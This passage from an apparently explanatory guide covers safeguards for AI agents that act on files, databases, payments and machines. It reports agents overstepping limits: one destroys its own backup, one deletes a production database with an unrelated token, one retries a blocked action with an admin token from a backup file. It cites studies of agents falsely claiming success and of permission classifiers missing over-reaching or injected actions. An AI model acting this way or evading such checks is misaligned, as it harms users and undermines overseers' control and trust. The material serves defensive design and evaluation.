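An agent can also make a backup and then destroy it. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, the blogger buildersitch describes telling Claude to remove a file completely from a project's history. Claude first created a backup branch, which is a second line of history in the same repository. It then ran a command that rewrote the whole repository, including the backup branch, and used an option that overrides the command's safety check. The command then deleted the old versions. The blogger, who had never uploaded the code to GitHub, mostly blames his own instructions.

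Many people on Reddit advised the options developer to upload everything to GitHub regularly. This helps if the agent can't reach the remote copy. But an agent that uploads code for the user has a credential for the remote repository, and with some credentials it can overwrite the history there too, if the remote service's permissions allow it.

Baude recovered his files through Dropbox. The agent had asked whether he could restore them from there or whether it should try again through the browser. If that browser was logged in to his Dropbox account, the agent may have been able to delete the stored versions too, in which case the recovery depended on the agent not doing so.

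The safest arrangement is for another machine to fetch the files on a schedule, using an account that can read the live folder, and store them where no credential on the agent's computer can delete or overwrite them. The backup program must also save real copies, not links. *The Symlink Trap*, on the blog timetobuildbob, describes a clean-up script that compared files with themselves through links and wrongly identified them as duplicates. Similarly, a backup check that only compares contents will report a match if the "backup" is a link to the original. The check should also confirm that the two are separate files, preferably on different disks.

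If the team copies the files every midnight and keeps each copy for 30 days, it can promise that a deletion noticed within 30 days will lose at most a day's work on the deleted files. Undoing a bad edit can lose more. If someone finds the wrongly converted prices after three weeks, restoring the old file also removes three weeks of correct additions, which someone has to put back by hand. After 31 days, no good copy is left to restore.

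## Guarding databases, payments and messages

After an agent changes local files, a team can compare the folder with an earlier copy. If the agent sends a request to another company's service, the gate has only that request and the reply. The service's code determines what the request does, and the team usually can't inspect that code or everything it changed.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its production database, the live one its customers depend on, was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. A credential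 didn't match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It found an API token (a string that works like a password for programs) in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours later. At the time, he believed the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and he had restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

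Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the API call had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

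A gate that read only this request would have had little information, because the volume's identifier, which began with `3d2c42fb`, doesn't show whether the volume belonged to staging or production. The gate could have looked up the volume's environment through Railway first and blocked any deletion in production. That rule works only if Railway returns the right environment and staging and production don't share a volume. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but a person could easily make the same guess.

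### Authority attached to a credential

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains for his services. He says Railway didn't let customers limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that this token covered the whole account.

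The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Abdelwahab's narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, but he doesn't mention one that allows only changes to domains. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token limited to that environment might still have allowed the holder to delete the production volume.

Norm Hardy described a related problem in 1988, which he called the confused deputy. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file, which the user had no permission to change. The compiler had permission, so it overwrote the bills. The operating system checked the compiler's authority but not whose request the compiler was carrying out.

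An email assistant can fail in the same way. Suppose a stranger writes to it, "Please forward last month's invoices to this address." If the assistant does so, the mail server accepts the request because the assistant has its owner's password, even though the stranger has no right to the invoices. At PocketOS, nobody had asked for the deletion, but the service also checked what the token allowed and had no information about the task.

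A better credential carries only the authority that one task needs. For a change of domain it might permit:

- one operation: add a domain
- one object: the booking website
- one period: the next 15 minutes

With this token, the agent could still have added a wrong domain, but Railway would have refused the deletion even if the request had bypassed every gate on Crane's side. *TraceGrant* (2026) goes further by tying each action to a contract for the task, with budgets that the agent uses up. A query result can justify a sensitive argument, such as a payee, only if the result came from the required tool and met the contract's conditions.

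### What can be taken back

*POLAR* (2026) cites a classical definition from automated planning, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that preceded it. Few actions on other people's systems fully meet this definition, so it helps to sort them by what can still be done about them afterwards.

| Possible afterwards | Example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
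| Undo | Restore a volume within its 48-hour window | The service was down in the meantime |
| Compensation | Refund a double charge, or correct a wrong price in an email | The customer's rent payment bounced, or a reader acted on the wrong price |
| Neither | A message that someone has read, or a patient's diagnosis sent to a stranger | The whole effect |

The owner of a leaked password can change it to prevent later use, but that doesn't reverse anything an intruder has already done.

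Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deletions and communications as irreversible. This is a sensible default, but Railway let users reverse a deletion made through one interface and carried out the same deletion immediately through another. Railway could also recover data that Crane could not. A team therefore has to classify each call it gives the agent by whether it can be reversed, who can reverse it and for how long.

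Services could supply this information themselves. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every reply include an "undo context" with any time limit and the details needed to reverse the call. If one service relies on others, the earliest deadline applies. For example, if a travel site allows cancellation for 24 hours but the airline allows it for only two, the agent's user has two hours to cancel. Some cloud services might undo an action but still charge for it.

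### Delaying the point of no return

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting an agent act first and having a person judge the result, since an outcome is often easier to check than the code that produces it. The GoEx system needs a way to undo each action or, failing that, a limit on the damage the action can do. It offers two kinds of undo for databases.

GoEx can have the model write a reverse operation for each database change. Suppose the model halves every price and proposes doubling them as the undo. A price of 10.00 becomes 5.00, and the undo restores it. But a price of 9.99 becomes 4.995, which the database rounds to 5.00, so the undo produces 10.00. GoEx tests the reverse operation first, but on a small database that the model makes up. If that database contains only round prices, the test will miss the error.

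The second kind uses a transaction, a group of changes that a database either keeps or discards as a whole. GoEx leaves the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. The database then guarantees that the changes can be undone, whatever the model wrote, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish.

Rolling back a database transaction can't unsend an email the agent sent during it. *Cordon* (2026) therefore holds external effects back until the whole task has passed its checks, so a task that fails them sends nothing. Once the emails are sent, Cordon no longer treats them as recoverable.

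If each step has to take effect before the next, the usual pattern is the saga, which dates from 1987 and gives each step a compensating operation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts it to agents. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't find a car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. These cancellations may cost money, or fail. Rollback of any kind is still rare in research on long-running agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found it in only 27 of 435 works.

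For patients, customers and others outside the system, damage confinement matters more than undo. GoEx searches the user's request for service names and gives the agent credentials only for the services it finds. A request to send a Slack message would therefore not give the agent access to the user's bank account. But a plain text search can't interpret an instruction like "don't touch my bank account", and a Slack credential may let the agent delete messages as well as send them.

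Railway responded to the PocketOS case with soft deletion. A volume deleted through the API now stays recoverable for 48 hours, and Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups. This would probably have been enough for Crane, who contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but it would not help with a deletion on Friday evening that nobody noticed until Monday. The guarantee holds only if the agent's token can't shorten the window. It also covers only volumes, so an agent with the database password could still empty every table and leave the volume in place.

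### A payment request that times out

Suppose the assistant asks a payment service to send Ana 200 dollars, and no reply arrives within 30 seconds. The request may have got lost, the payment may have gone through and the reply got lost, or the service may still be working on it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, evaluate an agent's next move against all three possibilities. For Ana's payment, the totals would be:

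| Next move | Request lost | Paid, reply lost | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a new request | $200 | $400 | $400 |
| Repeat the request with its original identifier, which the service honours | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $200 | $200 |

Checking the list of recent payments before trying again prevents a duplicate only if the first payment has already gone through and appears in the list. If the request is still in progress, the check fails because the list looks the same as it would if the request had been lost.

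Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem without a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose a policy always completes the payment within time *T* when the first request is lost. It must then send a second request by time *T*. If the first request is instead slow and takes effect after *T* + λ, where λ is the delay before a payment appears in the list, the policy receives the same information until then as if the request had been lost. It therefore sends the second request in this case too, and Ana is paid twice.

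Li also tested nine models on simulated services. When a request timed out because only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they first checked whether it had gone through. When the request was still in progress, they caused a duplicate in 56 per cent of runs. When the network delivered a request twice without any error, duplicates occurred in 74 per cent of runs, and checking afterwards could not have prevented them.

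A lookup of past actions that returns out-of-date results can be worse than no lookup. On services without one, the strongest models usually asked a simulated human operator, and duplicates occurred in 13 per cent of runs with an ambiguous failure, compared with 28 to 31 per cent on ordinary services that offered a lookup. Automatic retries in the software under the model were worse still, cutting the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72 to 50 per cent.

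Waiting before the check works if the limit on delays is known and short. When every slow request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99 per cent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait did so in only 84 per cent. These percentages depend on the simulated delays, but the proof applies to any service with no stated limit.

### Who has to keep which promise

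The remedy in the table's second row is a request identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key. The client, here the team's harness, must attach the key to the request. If the service has already acted on that key, it must return the original result without paying again.

**The harness chooses one identifier for each intended payment before the first attempt and reuses it for every retry.** In Li's tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier after a slow request caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no identifier, 68 per cent of the 56 retries caused one. In two cases an agent made up a new identifier for the retry, and the action happened twice both times.

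Ordinary software should handle the identifier, not the model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid identifier and a useless second one. The model retried with the valid identifier in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second one a "candidate recovery key", compared with 39 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". Two other models used the valid identifier every time, but software can store and reuse a string regardless of how a prompt describes it.

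Protection against repeated actions also depends on how the harness generates the identifier. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. If the harness recomputes the identifier for a retry that falls into the next block, the identifier changes and the service no longer recognizes the retry as a repeat. If the assistant needs to pay Ana 200 dollars twice within one block, the service will treat the second payment as a repeat. Using an invoice number as the identifier avoids both problems, provided each invoice calls for exactly one payment.

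**The service records the identifier and makes the payment as one indivisible step.** *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a draft protocol that adds a charge to a session's total before it sends the reply. If the reply gets lost and the service has no stable record of the request, a retry can add the charge again. The paper also describes a checkout interface that requires an identifier in its web version but leaves it optional in the version for agents' tools.

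The service must also recognise a repeated request while the first is still running, and refuse any request that reuses an identifier with a different amount or recipient.

**The service keeps identifiers for a stated time, and the harness stops retrying before then.** A draft internet standard for these identifiers leaves the period to each service. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that clients then have to check a simple condition:

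longest possible time between the first and last attempt < time the service keeps the identifier

Suppose the service keeps identifiers for 24 hours. A payment job times out on Friday afternoon, waits in a queue and runs again on Monday with the same identifier. The service no longer has a record of that identifier, so Ana may get a second 200 dollars.

If both sides meet these obligations, each identifier leads to at most one payment. To ensure the payment happens, the harness has to repeat the request until it gets an answer. If the service offers no identifiers, the harness can't guarantee both that the payment happens and that it happens only once. When a request gets no answer, the harness can ask a person to find out what happened instead of retrying.

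An unknown outcome can also let Ana receive more than the daily cap of 500 dollars. This happens if the gate removes a timed-out payment from her total and the payment later goes through. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) has a rule that a timeout or a missing receipt never releases reserved authority. Applied here, the 200 dollars count as spent until the service confirms that the payment failed and can't still happen. This keeps the cap intact, though the gate may block a legitimate payment for a while.

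### Reading completion back from the service

Agents often report success when the action failed or happened twice. In Li's main experiment, the agent declared the task completed in 90 per cent of the 1,279 runs that contained a duplicate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the database in a benchmark of everyday apps. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8 per cent of failed runs ended with a claim of success.

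In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 32 real cases, one of them disputed, in which a system claimed to have produced a correct or complete result and known facts contradicted the claim. In 13 cases the system had made something up, in eight the result was broken, and the rest involved side effects, partly finished work or gaming of the test. They selected cases because the claim was false, so the audit can't be used to estimate how often false claims occur.

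For each case, they also identified the least evidence that would have exposed the claim. Most cases needed a citation lookup, a log or a test run, and only three needed a check of an outside system's state. The audit is therefore better evidence for checking claims in general than for reading back from services, which Li's experiment supports more strongly. Of the 12 agent systems that Ng and colleagues examined, 11 recorded tool output, but only two, one of them a benchmark, documented a rule that withheld acceptance until the evidence was present.

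They propose that the harness accept a task as complete only when a fixed program has verified the required evidence without relying on what the agent reports. For Ana's payment, the program would retrieve all of the day's payments to her from the payment service and check that exactly one has the right invoice number, amount and status. If it looked up only the payment number the agent reported, it would miss a second payment. It should also use its own read-only credential, so that the agent can't supply the answer.

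A status of "accepted" may mean only that the service has queued the payment, and an email in the Sent folder may never have reached anyone. The harness should report what the service confirmed, such as "the bank accepted the payment at 14:05", and leave the task open if the claim requires more evidence. Because this check runs after the effect, it can't prevent the harm.

A service can also report its own state wrongly, as Railway's dashboard did with PocketOS's backups. Crane asked Railway directly whether recovery was possible and still had no answer more than 30 hours later.

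## Using model classifiers and human approval

A gate with the rule "delete nothing the user didn't ask the agent to delete" would have saved PocketOS's database. No ordinary program can apply that rule, because it would have to work out what the user meant. Rules that use words like "destructive" or "private" have the same problem. To enforce such a rule, a team needs a fallible judge, either a model or a person, to decide whether an action breaks it.

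### What the judge has to decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a Git repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

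Both commands would have been fine if the user had named those branches or that job. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests judges on such cases by keeping the operation fixed and changing only the permission. Ray ran a similar test with 123 tool calls from the AgentDojo benchmark. Each call appeared twice with identical text, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that reads only the call can do no better than chance on this test. When Ray also supplied the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and scored the rest equally, and one with half a billion scored every pair equally.

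### Misses and false blocks

A judge can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate:

- miss rate β = the share of violating actions that the judge allows
- false-block rate α = the share of permitted actions that the judge blocks

Many judges output a score for each action, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. The trade-off curve shows the lowest false-block rate available at each miss rate. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that the information available about an action determines the best possible curve. Giving judges more information can improve on that curve, but rewording the prompt or combining several judges with the same information can't.

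Claude Code's auto mode shows the trade-off in a real product. In this mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. (It is separate from the sandbox's auto-allow mode.) According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it is now the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions. The early version had two stages. A quick first stage decided yes or no with instructions to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasoned about whatever the first had flagged. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted, and false blocks on 10,000 ordinary ones:

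| | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first one flagged, so it can't lower the miss rate. The 17 per cent is also imprecise, since it amounts to about nine of only 52 actions. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much damage they do. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous. The first stage alone would let fewer than one through and wrongly block about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would let about two through and wrongly block 40. Adding the second stage would thus prevent about 800 interruptions for one extra miss, which is worthwhile if the miss deletes a scratch file but not if it deletes a production database. Even with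 both stages, about five in six blocks would be mistakes. *Same Operation, Different Permission* warns that users frustrated by repeated false denials may switch the guardrail off or grant broader permissions.

### How well people review commands

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being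 studied.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time. After 50 or more earlier prompts, their refusal rate fell to about 5 per cent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is called approval fatigue. Part of it might come from differences between testers, since those who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click quickly.

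Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Both stopped another 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110. People might do better if they reviewed only a few commands that a classifier had already flagged, but this experiment didn't test that.

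Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so an engineer with a production database open might well take more care. The experiment compares only miss rates, so a classifier that blocked every command would have received a perfect score.

Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. People with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

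The alternative to auto mode is often no review at all, as a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. When Claude Code does ask for approval, users reject 39 per cent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of prompts for single actions. Plans may be easier to compare with what the user wanted, and they come up less often. This is a reason for teams that want meaningful human approval to request it rarely and for decisions the person can judge, such as whether to delete the production database, rather than for dozens of shell commands.

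### The same classifier on ambiguous requests

An independent test gave a much worse result for auto mode, which let through 81.0 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4). In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts for running and maintaining computer systems. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves open the exact target, how much an action may affect or how risky it is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and Ji and colleagues compared auto mode's decision on each one with their own answer key.

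Part of the explanation is incomplete mediation, meaning that the classifier didn't check every action. Auto mode allowed file edits inside the project without running the classifier, on the grounds that users can review them through version control. These edits made up 36.8 per cent of the 253 actions. When the usual command-line tool for a job wasn't available, agents edited the files that held the system's state, which could have the same effect as running the tool. On clean-up tasks, where this happened most, auto mode missed 92.9 per cent of the over-reaching actions.

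The unchecked edits explain only a small part of the 81 per cent. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70.3 per cent of the over-reaching ones. It blocked the other 29.7 per cent, but it also blocked 31.9 per cent of the permitted actions, so its decisions on these requests were about as good as random guessing. Sending every edit to the same classifier wouldn't make it better at telling over-reaching actions from permitted ones.

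The same product missed 11 per cent in one study and 81 per cent in another mainly because the studies tested different kinds of action. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while AmPermBench concentrates on cases where the danger depends on what the user had authorised. Anthropic had already found this weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorised overwriting the shared history. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's earlier 17 per cent to the different workload.

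The classifier versions also differ. AmPermBench dates from April 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It made some of these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among the attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

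The published miss rates for auto mode therefore need a description of the actions next to them:

| Dangerous actions | Measured by | Reported | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions beyond what an employee wanted | Anthropic | By April 2026 | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | By April 2026 | 5.7% |
| Over-reaching actions on ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | April 2026 | 81.0% |
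| Synthetic attacks in coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | August 2026 | 12%, then 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | Anthropic | August 2026 | 11% |

None of these numbers measures the current version's miss rate on ambiguous requests. A team whose users write things like "tidy up the old servers" should measure that rate on its own cases.

### Giving the judge more to go on

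Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments so that they can't influence the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool outputs because attackers can plant instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, adding this text back made the classifier worse at catching over-reaching actions. Without it, however, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent deletes "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query result or made it up.

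Auto mode's classifier also can't reliably predict what a command will do when the harm is inside a program that the command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this with 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval, 71.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7 per cent in auto mode. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's own classifier.

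Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container first and records what it does. A judge then receives a short report of the effects, such as "modified src/app.js", and the system keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On the same tasks, the results in per cent were:

| What the judge receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6 | 61.8 |
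| The same, plus the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Without the observed effects, the judge could reduce harm only by being suspicious of everything. The third row is what we would expect from Ray's result, since new information makes a better trade-off possible. However, Caper may do better on these tasks than it would on others, because the harm is always a damaged file and the report shows changes to files.

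Caper has to block network access during the trial run, because restoring the container can't recall data that has already left. A tool could also detect the trial and delay its attack until later, and Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt this way. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a certain package before running the tests. The package sends the user's data to an attacker, and he doubts any version of auto mode could prevent this. A report of observed effects would show the package trying to connect to the internet, but any package that fetches files has to do that.

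### From one action to many

A miss rate describes one dangerous action, and a long session may contain several. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss among *n* dangerous proposals is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

If a judge misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands (β = 0.11) and an agent proposes ten of them (*n* = 10), the probability that the judge lets at least one through is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69 per cent.

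The 69 per cent figure depends on the strong assumption that the judge's decisions on the ten proposals are independent. If the proposals are one command with small changes, the judge may well treat them all alike, which would keep the chance closer to 11 per cent. If the agent learns from each refusal what the judge objects to, the chance could be higher than 69 per cent.

Auto mode limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. With three consecutive dangerous proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89³, about 30 per cent. In the other 70 per cent of cases, the classifier blocks all three and a person takes over approval.

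The risk also depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the judge misses 11 per cent of dangerous actions, the chance that it misses at least one in 1,000 actions is 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.11)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. Halving either the rate of dangerous proposals or the judge's miss rate would roughly halve this.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts supports

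Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test Claude Code against planted instructions. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Zero successes doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves this chance at 5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound:

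- With *n* = 720, the bound is about 0.4 per cent.
- With *n* = 72, it is about 4 per cent.

The second figure is right if the ten runs of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so that nine of them add almost no information. The correct figure is probably between the two. A tenfold difference matters a lot to someone whose agent reads thousands of web pages.

Both bounds apply only to scenarios like the 72 that Trajectory Labs wrote, and an attacker could invent a different kind. The testers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might do better.

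The test also provides little evidence about the classifier. Without auto mode or any other permission check, the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160, so the classifier could have prevented at most two. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's automatic review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that review. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the claim about planted instructions.

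### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

In these studies, someone picked a judge and then measured its miss rate. Ray works in the other direction. The team chooses the miss rate it will tolerate, δ, and a procedure called conformal calibration sets the threshold. It works as follows for a single action:

1. Collect *n* actions that are known to break the rule, and have the judge score each one.
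2. Calculate *k*, which is (*n* + 1) × δ rounded down to a whole number.
3. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every action that scores at least that much. If *k* is zero, block everything.

Suppose the team has 39 known violations and tolerates a miss rate of 5 per cent. Then *k* = 40 × 0.05 = 2, and the threshold is the second-lowest score. If a new violation resembles the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking (leaving ties aside). The gate misses the violation only if its score takes one of the lowest two places, which has a probability of 2/40, or 5 per cent. The argument works for any judge, but with a poor judge the threshold has to be low, so the gate blocks many permitted actions.

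The guarantee holds only on average across possible sets of examples. A team with an unlucky set of 39 could end up with a threshold that misses 10 per cent of violations, and it could not detect this from the procedure.

Ray tried the procedure with 23 judges on AgentDojo. At a target of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything because there were too few examples. AgentDojo supplied 35 violations, and Ray used half of them at a time to set the threshold. With 18 examples, *k* is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero. A 5 per cent target needs at least 19 examples, however good the judge is.

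Longer sessions need far more calibration examples. To keep the chance of any miss in a session of 20 actions below 5 per cent, the basic method divides the 5 per cent equally among the actions. This allows a 0.25 per cent chance of a miss per action, which takes at least 399 examples. A team can avoid this division by calibrating on whole recorded sessions, if future sessions will resemble those.

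At a 10 per cent target, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed 1.0 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of permitted items. The judges in this test read only the instructions, without the preceding history, which limits how well any judge could have done.

The certificate depends mostly on the assumption that future violations will resemble past ones. This assumption may fail when the team gives the agent a new tool or replaces the model, because the violations change. It's also hard to check, since dangerous actions are rare and a team may wait months for enough new examples. Ray proves that the certificate also weakens when somebody can alter the text the judge reads.

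### What the agent does after a block

The gate can make future violations different from past ones, because an agent that meets a refusal proposes something it wouldn't otherwise have proposed. Ray argues that ordinary logs can't reveal this. Suppose two agents behave identically when nobody blocks them, but after a block, one stops and the other tries a new violation. Records made without a gate look the same for both, and the judge's error rates on those records are the same, but the second agent is more dangerous to guard. A team has to run its agent with the gate in place to find out which kind it has.

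Ray did this with a small open model as the agent, over 949 AgentDojo episodes containing planted instructions. Two open models served as judges, one smaller than the agent and one of the same size:

| | No gate | 3-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

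The fall from 45 successful attacks to 4 is far too large to be chance, but the gate achieved it by blocking most of the agent's calls. Blocking 78 per cent of calls at random would leave about ten successful attacks, if each attack needed a single call and the agent didn't retry. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the judge blocked 85 per cent of calls and task completion fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The fall from 45 to 30 with the other judge could be chance.

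In a separate run, Ray compared 389 matched pairs of episodes with and without the stricter gate. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 pairs and only with it in five, where the agent took a different path after being blocked. For the more lenient gate, the counts were 29 and 22, so it led to nearly as many successful attacks as it prevented.

An agent may also keep trying after a block when no attacker is involved. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a run in which a coding agent tried to clear a lock through an administrative address. A gate blocked the request, and the agent tried again with other credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate blocked all seven attempts, and the agent described them openly in its final message. If the gate had relied on a judge that misses 11 per cent of such attempts, the chance of at least one of seven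 independent attempts getting through would have been 56 per cent.

With each refusal, Anthropic tells its agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block, but the model may not follow this instruction. The harness can add a firmer limit by recording what it refused. After refusing a request to clear the lock, for example, it could reject every further request to the same address, whichever credential the agent uses, until a person has reviewed the case.

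## Limiting what an agent can do through machines

A gate for machines has to approve or reject commands quickly, because a machine can keep moving during the review. A warehouse robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during a one-second review, whereas a payment can wait in a queue while a judge or a manager reviews it. When the gate rejects a command, it also has to bring the machine into a safe state.

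An ordinary instruction can lead to an unsafe motion. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Barak Or gives the example of an operator who tells a warehouse robot to "move to the target pallet". A check on the wording finds nothing wrong, but the robot's map is out of date, so the model plans a shortcut through an aisle that is no longer free. If the motor controller relies on the same map, it may carry out the command. The review calls this a silent failure because no component reports an error.

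To prevent the collision, a gate needs facts that are not in the instruction:

- **Position:** where the robot is, and how wrong that estimate could be.
- **Speed:** how fast the robot is moving, and how quickly it can slow down with its current load.
- **Surroundings:** what is nearby, what is moving, and which areas the sensors can't see.
- **Timing:** how old the measurements are, and how long a command takes to have an effect.
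- **Fallback:** what the machine will do if the gate refuses, and whether that will work from its present state.

Cameras supply only some of these facts. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. A target position can also go out of date before the robot acts on it.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

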